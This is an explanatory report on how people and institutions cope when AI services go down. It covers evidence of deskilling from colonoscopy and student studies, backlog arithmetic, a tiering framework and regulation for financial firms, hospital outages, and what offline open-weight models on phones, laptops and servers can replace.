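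In the Korean study, people who carried on without AI found that everything took longer. They searched the web, which now felt laborious, asked colleagues, worked overtime or accepted lower quality. One student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Several had been reluctant to bother other people with questions, yet two found human help better than the AI's. Participants also reported understanding their work better and feeling that it was their own. The study had ten volunteers, too few to show how common any of this is. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption (2026)* found frustration, anxiety and jokes on Reddit during a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, but people who calmly got on with their work had little reason to post.

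### Do doctors lose the skill?

Working without AI is a good fallback only if people can still do the work. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In a 2025 study of 19 Polish endoscopists in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

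The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so anything else that changed in those months could explain the fall. The doctors were busier, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The patients may also have differed, though *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* points out that the known differences in patients and procedures should have led to more detection, not less. Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Someone used to a machine pointing at the screen might look less carefully without it, and could perhaps correct this in a week.

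A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which an endoscopist found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
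|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that AI is harmless to skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI also didn't measurably help them while they used it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning the job over those years, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

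### Experiments on students and volunteers

Randomised experiments provide the missing comparison group. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some volunteers an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, removed it without warning, and then gave everyone three more problems to do alone. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

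In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying the answers. So they ran a second experiment that tested everyone's ability before introducing the AI. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found worse performance after the AI was removed.

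In the second experiment, the loss was concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for hints is safe.

These experiments lasted about a quarter of an hour, too short a time for people to forget how to subtract fractions. The AI users probably did worse because they had missed a dozen practice problems and because losing the help was discouraging. A few more problems might have closed the gap. Longer studies are more worrying for people who are still learning. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse on their own, though a version designed to tutor them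 did less harm.

Other studies of students point in different directions:

- *Faster Completion, Less Learning (2026)* compares word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they can't. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems.
- In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough (2026)*, an AI tutor raised students' homework scores on mathematical proofs, but the benefit did not carry over to exams.
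- *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI (2026)* describes a trial with 211 undergraduates in which access to AI improved learning. The students used it most often to have concepts explained.

How well prepared people are for an outage seems to depend a great deal on how they use AI. A student who asks it why a proof works may be better prepared than one who never had AI, but copying the proof teaches little that would help.

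### What practice preserves

Pilots have used automation for decades, and researchers can safely test them in simulators. In 2014, Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' skills at controlling the aircraft and scanning the instruments had held up fairly well, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. How well they kept these thinking skills seemed to depend on whether they actively followed what the automation was doing.

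Practice still helps with physical skills. Ebbatson and colleagues found in 2010 that airline pilots who had recently flown more by hand controlled a simulated aircraft better.

If what holds for airline pilots also holds for people who use AI, a translator who has spent five years correcting machine output will still know both languages but may have lost some of her ability to plan a difficult passage from scratch. She would keep more of it if she regularly compared the machine's choices with her own. The analogy is limited, because airlines select and train their pilots and regulators require regular simulator tests, while most people who use a chatbot at work have never had to show that they can manage without it.

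### From short outages to long ones

The main worry about long outages rests on an argument with three premises:

1. People get through short outages largely by waiting.
2. They cannot wait out a long one.
3. The longer they rely on AI, the more of the skill needed to replace it they lose.

If all three are true, a society could get through hundreds of short outages without much harm and still be badly prepared for a long one.

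The diary study supports the first premise fairly well, and the trading data are consistent with it, but it fails for anyone who needs an answer immediately. The second is close to common sense, since deadlines pass and backlogs grow, but it doesn't mean that work stops. Italy's programmers lost ChatGPT for a month and still produced most of their usual output. The third premise is the weakest, because the Polish and Norwegian studies conflict and the experiments with volunteers are too short to show much about years of reliance.

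Short outages reveal little about how well people can work without AI. In an invented example, one translator worked for ten years before she had AI. Without it, she produces 60% of her normal output in the first week, 70% in the second, 80% in the third and 90% in the fourth, so over four weeks she loses 40% + 30% + 20% + 10% = 100% of a week's work. Her younger colleague, who trained with AI from the start, produces 30% and does not improve without a teacher, so he loses 4 × 70% = 2.8 weeks of work. In a one-day outage, she loses 0.4 of a day's work and he loses 0.7. Both can catch up by Friday, so their employer would have no reason to notice the difference.

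The usual reply is that people relearn quickly. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in 1885 that he could relearn a list of meaningless syllables faster than he had first learned it, though after a month he saved only about a fifth of the time. A skill used for years probably returns much faster. In Italy, output was no longer clearly below normal in the second and third weeks of the ban, which could mean that people were relearning or, equally, that they had set up a VPN. Output dipped again in the fourth week, when Italy had a public holiday on the Tuesday and many people may have taken the Monday off too.

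Many parents and teachers had similar fears about calculators, which they expected to ruin children's arithmetic. When Hembree and Dessart reviewed 79 studies in 1986, they found that pupils who used calculators generally did as well or better with pencil and paper, except in the fourth grade. But those pupils were still having ordinary lessons. In his interview with Lee, Cheng also compares AI to calculators. He notes that schools still teach arithmetic although everyone has a calculator, and that people who don't understand the logic may not notice an AI's mistakes.

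The reply is therefore stronger for people who learned their work before AI than for those who have never done it any other way. Most workplaces still have plenty of people who learned before AI, but they will retire. If their successors learn mainly by copying answers, a long outage in 2040 could do much more harm than the same outage today, even if no individual has forgotten anything. Employers can slow this loss of skill by having staff practice the work without AI.

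### People who rely on AI outside work

The studies of lost access cover programmers, investors, students and office workers. None measured what happens to people who depend on AI for medical advice, translation, companionship or help with a disability. The study by Oh and colleagues deliberately left out emotional dependence.

**Medical advice.** Someone who asks a chatbot at night whether a child's fever is dangerous can usually call a helpline or go to a hospital instead. But a widespread outage could send many people to the same helpline at once. Some would probably give up and wait until morning, which would usually be harmless but occasionally very dangerous. An outage could also help some people, because chatbots sometimes give bad advice. Researchers could study this fairly easily by comparing calls to medical helplines during and outside known AI outages, as Cheng and colleagues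 did with share trades.

When a translation app stops working, a tourist can point at the menu, but a refugee who uses the app to describe her symptoms to a doctor needs an interpreter. A small town may not have one who speaks her language, and she can't learn the doctor's language during an outage.

**Disability.** Blind people can use AI to read letters, check the date on a carton of milk or find out what is in front of them. The app Be My Eyes began by connecting blind users with sighted volunteers by video and added an AI assistant in 2023, so users can still turn to a volunteer if the AI fails. This works only if they have a network connection and enough volunteers are still available after years of the AI answering most questions. People who use AI to speak or to organise their day may have more trouble finding a substitute.

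Companies have closed or changed AI companions before, which provides some direct evidence of how people react to losing one. When the companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023, Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users. Some were hardly affected, others grieved as they would for a person, and some tried to recreate their companion on another platform. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users said they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. These users had access to another chatbot the whole time, so a second provider may be little comfort to someone who misses a particular companion.

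These cases involved permanent closure or replacement. A temporary outage might be easier to bear because users expect the companion to return. But during a war or a long power cut, a lonely person could lose it when friends and relatives are hard to reach. Employee surveys and code records may be especially likely to miss the people this would hurt most.

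## How institutions keep working without AI

A student can put off an essay until her AI assistant returns, but a bank that cannot check payments for fraud has to hold its customers' money or risk sending it to thieves. Institutions are better able than individuals, though, to decide beforehand which services must continue and to pay for another way to deliver them. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), by University of Oxford computer scientist Jonathan Shelby, proposes a method for doing this, written with British and European financial firms in mind.

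He argues that most rules and standards for AI concern whether a system is accurate, fair and well documented. A system can be all of these and still leave a firm helpless when its provider fails. He overstates the contrast a little, since the EU's AI Act mentions backup plans as one way to make high-risk systems robust. He also describes a plausible split inside firms, in which one committee checks the AI models, another team plans for outages, and the two rarely share a list of what the firm uses.

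### Shelby's five steps

A firm starts with its most important services, such as making payments, and lists every AI component each one depends on. Some are easy to miss, because suppliers build AI into products that firms bought for other reasons, and teams add it to their work without telling whoever keeps the list. Firms also often lack deep knowledge of the AI they buy. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) describes a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI systems from other companies, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Yet outside suppliers provided 53% of the most important systems, up from 35% in 2024.

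The firm then rates each component by criticality, meaning how badly its loss would damage the service, and by substitutability. Shelby defines three classes of substitutability:

- Substitutable: the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in an acceptable time.
- Degradable: the service could fall back on something worse, such as manual work or a fixed set of rules, and still keep the disruption within the limit the firm has set.
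- Irreducible: there is no workable fallback, so the service stops when the AI stops.

Combining the two ratings gives four tiers.

| Tier | Criticality | Class | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, get assurances from the provider, plan an exit and try to create a substitute |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
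| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Make sure the component does not creep into critical services |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

Shelby's table of tiers does not mention components that are degradable and of low criticality, but they presumably belong in Tier 4.

In the third step, the firm sets its impact tolerances. An impact tolerance is the most disruption to a service that the firm has decided it can bear, often stated as a length of time. A time limit does not catch silent degradation. Shelby imagines a lender that moves into a new market. Its model scores every application on time, but the scores grow less accurate because the new applicants differ from the old ones. The service is never down, so the lender never exceeds its tolerance. Shelby therefore wants firms to set a second tolerance, for wrong answers, and to decide in advance when they will treat a running model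 as failed.

Next, the firm tests its fallbacks by using them. Many firms name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby accepts this only if the firm still employs enough people, they practise often, and they can still do the job without AI, which the conflicting studies of doctors leave uncertain. If any of these conditions fails, he calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the component as irreducible, whatever the firm's records show.

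Last, the firm lists everything it gets from each provider. One company's model might answer customers, read new clients' documents and help staff write reports. The firm might cope with losing any one of these, but a failure at the provider would stop all three at once. Shelby recommends building software so that the firm can swap one model for another, which helps as long as the two providers don't fail together.

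Shelby reports no trial of his proposed framework, and his examples are invented firms, so there is no evidence yet that a firm using it recovers faster than one without it. He acknowledges that the ratings are matters of judgement. A manager who rates a component "degradable" avoids a difficult conversation with the board, so firms may need somebody else to check the ratings. He also concedes that detecting wrong answers is much harder when the model belongs to another company that can change it without notice.

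### A bank that has scrapped its old rules

One of Shelby's examples is a bank that watches payments for signs of crime. It used to do this with a rules engine, which applies fixed rules such as flagging any large transfer to a new account, but it now uses an AI model instead. Payments are a critical service, so if the bank has shut down the old engine and has no other way to check them, the model belongs in Tier 1.

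This might have gone unnoticed when the bank approved the model, because the model could be more accurate than the rules it replaced. Shelby advises the bank to seek assurances about the model and its provider, watch for silent degradation, and plan how to continue without the model. Maintaining the old rules would make the model degradable and move it to Tier 2.

Silent degradation could cause the bank's model to let criminal payments through or block legitimate ones. Shelby suggests checking models against test cases with known answers. Suppose the bank adds 200 invented suspicious payments to the model's work each day. The model normally flags 95% of them, or 190. If the bank treats the model as failed when it flags fewer than 180, chance would cause a false alarm less than once a year. If the model got worse and caught only 80%, it would flag about 160, and the bank would almost certainly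 detect the problem that day.

A small test is much less reliable. With 20 test payments and the same 90% limit, the bank would have a false alarm about every two weeks, and a model that caught only 80% would still pass one day in five.

This test can detect a change in the model, such as an unannounced update by the provider. But it would miss the problem Shelby's lender had, where the customers changed while the model stayed the same, because the test cases wouldn't reflect the new customers. To detect that, a firm has to compare its current customers with earlier ones and have people check a sample of real decisions.

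Switching back to the old fixed rules would also create more work, because they tend to flag more legitimate payments than a good model does, and someone has to review each one. The fallback therefore needs enough reviewers as well as software, or flagged payments will pile up.

### How a three-day outage becomes a two-month backlog

An invented call centre shows how long such a queue can last. It receives 10,000 calls a day. An AI assistant handles 8,000 of them and staff handle the other 2,000, though the staff could manage 2,400. If the AI fails, 10,000 − 2,400 = 7,600 calls go unanswered each day, which makes 22,800 after three days. When the AI returns, the staff can answer 400 old calls a day on top of the new ones. Clearing the backlog takes 22,800 / 400 = 57 days if no caller gives up. In general:

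Days to recover = days of outage × (daily shortfall / daily spare capacity)

Extra staff and simpler automation greatly change the result. In the table, the extra staff can answer 1,600 calls a day and stay until the backlog is gone. The simpler automation is an old-fashioned phone menu that handles 4,000 easy requests a day, such as balance checks, while the AI is down.

| Measure | Unanswered calls after three days | Days to clear them |
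|---|---|---|
| None | 22,800 | 57 |
| Extra staff from the first day | 18,000 | 9 |
| Extra staff once the AI returns | 22,800 | About 11 |
| Phone menu | 10,800 | 27 |
| Phone menu, and extra staff from the first day | 6,000 | 3 |

The extra staff reduce the backlog by only about a fifth, but they cut the recovery from 57 days to 9 because they raise spare capacity from 400 calls a day to 2,000. They are worth having even if they cannot start until the outage is over.

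Triage, which means answering the most urgent calls first, changes who is left in the queue but not how long it is. Suppose 1,500 of the daily calls are urgent, from people whose cards have been stolen or whose rent has not gone through. If staff answer calls at random, they miss 76% of the urgent ones, or 3,420 over three days. If they can pick out the urgent calls, they can answer all of them and still take 900 others a day. In many call centres, however, the AI now does this sorting.

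The 57-day figure assumes that the AI cannot help with the backlog. If it could take 2,000 extra calls a day after it returned, the queue would be gone in nine and a half days. This may be realistic for simple questions, but the provider's other customers would be catching up at the same time, so the provider might limit how much each could use.

The 57-day estimate also assumes that nobody gives up, which is unrealistic. If a tenth of the people waiting gave up each day, the queue would disappear in about 18 days, but about two-thirds of the callers would never get an answer. A bank that measured its recovery by the length of the queue would therefore overestimate how well it had done.

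The same formula gives the longest outage a firm can tolerate. If this call centre has to clear any backlog within ten days, it can tolerate an AI outage of 10 × 400 / 7,600 = 0.53 days, or about half a day. Shelby places a customer-service assistant in Tier 2 on the condition that the firm's staff could handle the calls. This call centre's staff could handle 24% of the calls, so the firm should not rely on them as a fallback for outages much longer than half a day.

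### What happened when hospitals lost their computers

The call centre example assumes that staff work as well without AI as they did with it, which is optimistic. Hospitals offer better evidence of what people can do when their systems fail, because criminals often attack them with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, nearly 75% of such attacks on US hospitals affected patient care. The effects included diverted ambulances, unavailable computer systems and delays to planned treatment.

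In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found no significant change in total activity across all trusts during the week of the attack. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, with emergency admissions down 4% and planned admissions down 9%. Deaths did not rise measurably. The hospitals seem to have coped partly by postponing less urgent care.

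Another study appears to contradict this. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that trusts affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about seven points higher in 2017, after adjusting for other differences. If 100 on the index means the expected number of deaths, as it usually does, deaths would have had to nearly quintuple during the week of the attack to raise the year's figure that much, and Ghafur and colleagues would have noticed such an increase. It is more likely that the trusts with vulnerable computers also had other problems that raised their mortality.

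Longer attacks seem to have killed people. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023) that when ransomware struck a US hospital, the death rate among Medicare patients already admitted there rose from about 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. These patients could not easily go elsewhere, and their nurses and doctors had to work without patient records.

When a cyberattack disables one hospital, patients at nearby hospitals can suffer too. In May 2021, ransomware disabled the systems of a hospital group in San Diego for about a month, and ambulances took patients to neighbouring hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* examined two neighbouring emergency departments that were not attacked. The median wait rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the share of patients who left without seeing a doctor rose from 2.6% to 5.1%.

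*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* summarises a study by Pham and colleagues of people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. At hospitals near the one under attack, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The numbers were small (one survivor in 22 patients would be 4.5%), so the true effect could be much smaller. But crowded emergency departments cause delays, and a delay of a few minutes matters a great deal in a cardiac arrest.

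Ordinary failures of electronic records do less harm. Harrison and colleagues (2019) compared patients who had surgery during a record-system outage with similar patients who had surgery at other times. The outage group had slightly longer operations and hospital stays, but death rates within 30 days did not differ. Paper forms and phone calls can evidently replace a record system for a few hours, though work is somewhat slower.

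Fallbacks work less well if staff don't know how to use them. Larsen and colleagues (2018) studied 76 safety reports linked to record-system outages at a group of US hospitals, many of them about laboratory samples and results. In nearly half, staff had not followed the outage procedures or the hospital had none. Staff file such reports when something goes wrong, so the sample exaggerates how often the procedures fail. Still, it suggests that some hospitals had fallbacks that Shelby would call fictional.

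A procedure that works for an afternoon may fail over a month. The University of Vermont Medical Center lost access to its electronic records for about four weeks after a cyberattack in October 2020, and clinicians who had trained on computers had to learn to write orders by hand.

Drills should help, but none of these studies compares hospitals that had practised with hospitals that had not, so they cannot show how much. Hospitals can also look for bottlenecks without involving patients. *Simulating the overload of medical processes due to system failures* describes a computer model of trauma patients moving through a hospital whose imaging system has failed. Such a model could show where queues would form, but not whether tired staff would remember where to find the paper forms.

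For most hospitals today, losing an AI service would do less damage than these attacks did, because staff would still have their records, scanners and telephones. But an AI outage could affect more hospitals. The attackers in San Diego hit only one hospital group, so ambulances could go to other hospitals. If every hospital in a city relied on the same AI provider to read scans or assign beds, an outage would slow them all down at once.

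### What the law requires of financial firms

Financial firms have some of the most detailed legal duties to keep working when their technology fails. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and others since January 2025. They have to manage the risks of their computer systems, report serious incidents, test whether they can withstand disruption, and keep a register of their technology suppliers. Suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). The rules cover AI that supports a financial service, as they do any other software.

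British banks and insurers must identify their important business services, set an impact tolerance for each, and show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. These duties took full effect in 2025, and Shelby notes that the FCA applies them to AI as well. Firms can choose their own fallback. If a bank ran the hypothetical call centre and had set a tolerance of ten days for clearing a backlog, a written statement about human oversight would not be enough, but the bank could meet the tolerance by adding staff, adding both staff and a phone menu, or giving the AI fewer calls in the first place.

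Regulators can also supervise the suppliers directly, but only those designated as critical. On 18 November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designated 19. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities started from financial firms' registers of contracts. This approach may understate the importance of AI developers, because a bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud has its contract with Amazon.

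Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) points out that some companies missing from the list could arguably have qualified, and that a global outage happened the day regulators published it. The outage was at Cloudflare, which was not on the list, and it blocked OpenAI's websites.

Under Part XVIII of the Financial Services and Markets Act, the UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026. It added five financial technology and data suppliers, including Bloomberg and BlackRock, on 17 November, according to Wraight (2026) in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Designated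 companies have to run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor.

Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Both include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which make AI models and sell access to other companies' models, but the authorities chose them mainly as cloud providers. If regulators count those models among the services that finance depends on, they could supervise AI through these three companies.

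This may soon change in the EU. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). They gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. They would not have to wait to be designated, because companies can apply, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

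### Where the law stops

Designation would not guarantee that an AI service keeps running. Under DORA, supervisors can inspect a provider and fine it for withholding information, but they can only recommend changes to how it works. If a provider ignores a serious recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it, which would cause the loss of service that the rules are meant to prevent. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over cloud providers, even though the list names some of their European subsidiaries. The same doubts would apply to American AI companies.

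British regulators can make and enforce rules for designated suppliers to financial firms. But the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans. A bank therefore cannot use regulators' supervision of its supplier as an excuse for a long outage.

A bigger gap is that each firm plans alone. Ten banks might each have a sound plan to hire 30 temporary workers, all from the same agency. Only a test of many firms together would reveal the overlap. According to the industry body UK Finance, the Bank of England is considering adding AI scenarios to its tests, with an emphasis on failures that hit several firms at once. The Bank also expects resilience from important technology suppliers that the Treasury has not designated.

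Outside finance, the duties are usually looser. The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water to plan for business continuity and to consider risks from their suppliers. British local authorities must have continuity plans under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and US hospitals need a plan for working without electronic patient data. But these rules don't generally require an institution to limit how much each essential service can be disrupted and show that it could stay within those limits if an AI supplier failed. Many other employers, such as translation agencies, have no comparable duty.

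Financial supervision does little to fill this gap. *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* makes clear that regulators oversee only the services that designated companies provide to the financial sector. If a hospital and a bank used the same AI model, regulators could examine whether the bank's service would survive a failure, but the hospital would benefit only if the provider made any resulting improvements for all its customers.

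### The cost of idle capacity

One objection to fallbacks is that reserve staff and equipment cost money every year, while a long outage may never come. Suppose each person at the invented call centre answers 50 calls a day and costs £40,000 a year. Answering every call without the AI would take another 7,600 / 50 = 152 people, at about £6.1 million a year. If a three-day outage happened once in ten years, the firm would spend £61 million to answer 22,800 calls, or almost £2,700 per call, which few customers would pay to hear their balance a few days sooner.

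This is a good argument against keeping a complete replacement for the AI, but institutions can keep reserves for essential functions only. Shelby's tiers likewise concentrate effort on critical services and leave the rest with ordinary monitoring. The call centre's existing staff can answer all 1,500 urgent calls, provided they can identify them without the AI. To clear the backlog within ten days, the centre needs 32 more people, whom it could borrow from other departments. Keeping them in practice with one day each a month on the phones would take 384 working days a year, or less than two full-time jobs, and they would be answering real calls on those days. A small model on the firm's own computers might handle some of the routine calls.

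Postponing less urgent work helps less the longer an outage lasts. A customer's change of address can wait three days, but after two months his new bank card may have gone to a stranger at the old address. Institutions therefore need to identify which functions are essential after a day, a week and a month, and the list will get longer each time. Staff borrowed from other departments may also be unavailable if those departments have lost the same AI.

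Competition makes even a modest reserve harder to pay for. A bank that keeps one has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, while much of the harm from an outage falls on others, such as shops that cannot take payments. This is the best reason to require reserves by law rather than leave them to each firm. Maintaining an old rules engine is also cheaper than rebuilding it after the people who understood it have left, and Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace such people gradually.

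## What models that run offline can replace

An offline-capable model runs on local hardware without a network connection. During an outage, a small one might handle some of a call centre's routine calls. Phone makers build a few such models into their devices. Most of the others are open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. How much of a lost AI service these models can replace depends largely on the hardware, because a phone, a laptop and a server in a hospital or town hall can run very different models.

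### What to store before the network fails

A model's weights are usually the biggest download. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, a 1-gigabyte phone model downloads in 80 seconds. Amazon's Ergo, one of the strongest open-weight models, is 626 gigabytes even in its most compressed version, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch* (2026). Downloading it on the same connection would take about 14 hours.

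A program has to load the model's weights and run them on the device's chips. Phones often use one called llama.cpp, while large servers tend to use vLLM or SGLang. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Ergo works with both server programs, but may be difficult to run on other chips at first because Amazon optimised it for its own. An engineer should get the model running before an outage, while she can still look up error messages online.

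Retrieval lets a model use reference documents instead of relying on memory. In *Pocket RAG*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a first-aid app for Android phones that stores World Health Organization manuals as short passages. When someone asks a question, the app finds passages that contain the same medical terms, ranks them by how closely their meaning matches the question, and gives the best ones to the model with the question. An index of 8,000 passages takes about 120 megabytes, and the phone must also store a second small model that compares meanings.

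Open-weight models usually need no licence key, but a commercial app built around one may check the user's subscription online every time it starts. The licence can also restrict what an institution may do with a model, and Ergo uses Amazon's own licence rather than a standard open-source one. The simplest way to test whether a model works offline is to switch off every connection and ask it a question. Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026), in *HandsOnAid*, ran this test on another first-aid assistant with the charger also unplugged.

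### Memory and speed

The memory that a model's weights need follows from their number and precision:

Memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 GB, and one with a trillion needs 500 GB. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so it should need 550 GB. Its actual file is 14% larger, probably because Amazon stores some parameters at higher precision.

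Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits, so rounding them to 4 bits makes the model four times smaller but somewhat less accurate. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026) compared six small models at 2, 4 and 6 bits. Moving from 2 to 4 bits roughly doubled their average score on four tests, while moving from 4 to 6 raised it by only about 10%. The weights must share the device's memory with the conversation, the document index and the app. Kang and colleagues had to fit all of these into 2 GB, the limit they give for an Android app.

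A model writes in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. For every token, the chip has to read all the weights it uses from memory, and this usually takes longer than the calculation:

Tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

If a laptop can read 50 GB per second from memory, a 4 GB model can produce at most 50 / 4 = 12.5 tokens a second. That is fast enough for most conversations, since people read about 4.8 tokens a second on average, according to a study cited in *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Actual speeds can be much lower. At the same bandwidth, a model with 2 billion parameters could in theory produce 50 tokens a second, but the timings Salvi and colleagues recorded on a Pixel 7 Pro phone imply about eight.

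Many large models read only part of their weights for each token. Developers divide most of the weights into groups called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Ergo has 256 experts and uses eight per token, plus one that is always active. Including the other shared parts, the weights read for each token total 55 billion parameters, or 27.5 GB at 4 bits. A server that reads 1,000 GB per second could produce up to 36 tokens a second, compared with fewer than two if it had to read all the weights. The server still needs room for all of them, because the next token may require different experts.

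*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B fits on an Apple computer with 128 GB of memory. The model has 120 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion for each token, so it can run faster than a model that uses all of its 8 billion.

### Running on batteries and sunlight

A laptop with a 60 watt-hour battery that draws 30 watts while a model is generating text would run for two hours on one charge. If the model generates 12.5 tokens a second, that is 90,000 tokens. A 200-word answer takes about 270 tokens and 22 seconds, so one charge is enough for about 330 answers.

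A 50-watt solar panel that gets the equivalent of four hours of full sun a day, and loses 30% in charging, supplies 50 × 4 × 0.7 = 140 Wh. A laptop that draws 6 watts when idle uses 48 Wh of that to stay on for eight hours. It draws another 24 watts while the model is writing, so the remaining 92 Wh cover 3.8 hours of writing, or about 640 answers. In a northern winter, with one hour of full sun a day, the panel supplies 35 Wh, which is too little to keep the laptop on for eight hours even if nobody uses the model.

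Phones need much less energy. Measurements by Guégain and Coignion imply that a model with 1 billion parameters uses about 0.25 joules per token on an iPhone 14, which has a 12.7 Wh battery. A 200-word answer would use about 0.15% of a full charge, so the battery would last for nearly 700 answers. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 500 prompts per charge.

| | Phone | Laptop | Server |
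|---|---|---|---|
| Model, at 4 bits | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | Ergo, 1.1 trillion |
| Memory for weights | 0.5 GB | 4 GB | 626 GB |
| Assumed bandwidth | 50 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 1,000 GB/s |
| Speed limit | 100 tokens/s | 12.5 tokens/s | 36 tokens/s |
| Energy per 200-word answer | 0.02 Wh | 0.18 Wh | 2 Wh |

The server figure assumes the machine draws 1 kilowatt and answers one person at a time. Running it all day would take 24 kilowatt-hours, or about eight litres of diesel in a typical generator, which a hospital could probably spare. A server uses much less energy per token when many people use it at once, because it can read the weights once for all of them. On the server that Guégain and Coignion tested, handling 100 requests together cut the energy per token by about 80%. That took the server from using more energy per token than the phones to using about a third as much.

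Running a model for long sessions heats a phone, which then slows down to avoid overheating. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) warns that this can also drain the battery faster, and suggests switching to a smaller model when the phone gets hot. Running the model more slowly from the start also helps. Zou and colleagues found that cutting speed by 20% on one phone produced 40% more tokens from the same energy, counting only the energy used by the AI chip and memory.

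### How far the best open-weight models trail

An institution with a large enough server would lose only a few months of AI progress by switching to an open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available hosted model first reached each open-weight model's score on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Among open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which a hosted model had reached 93 days earlier, and Ergo scored 323, which a hosted model had reached 177 days earlier.

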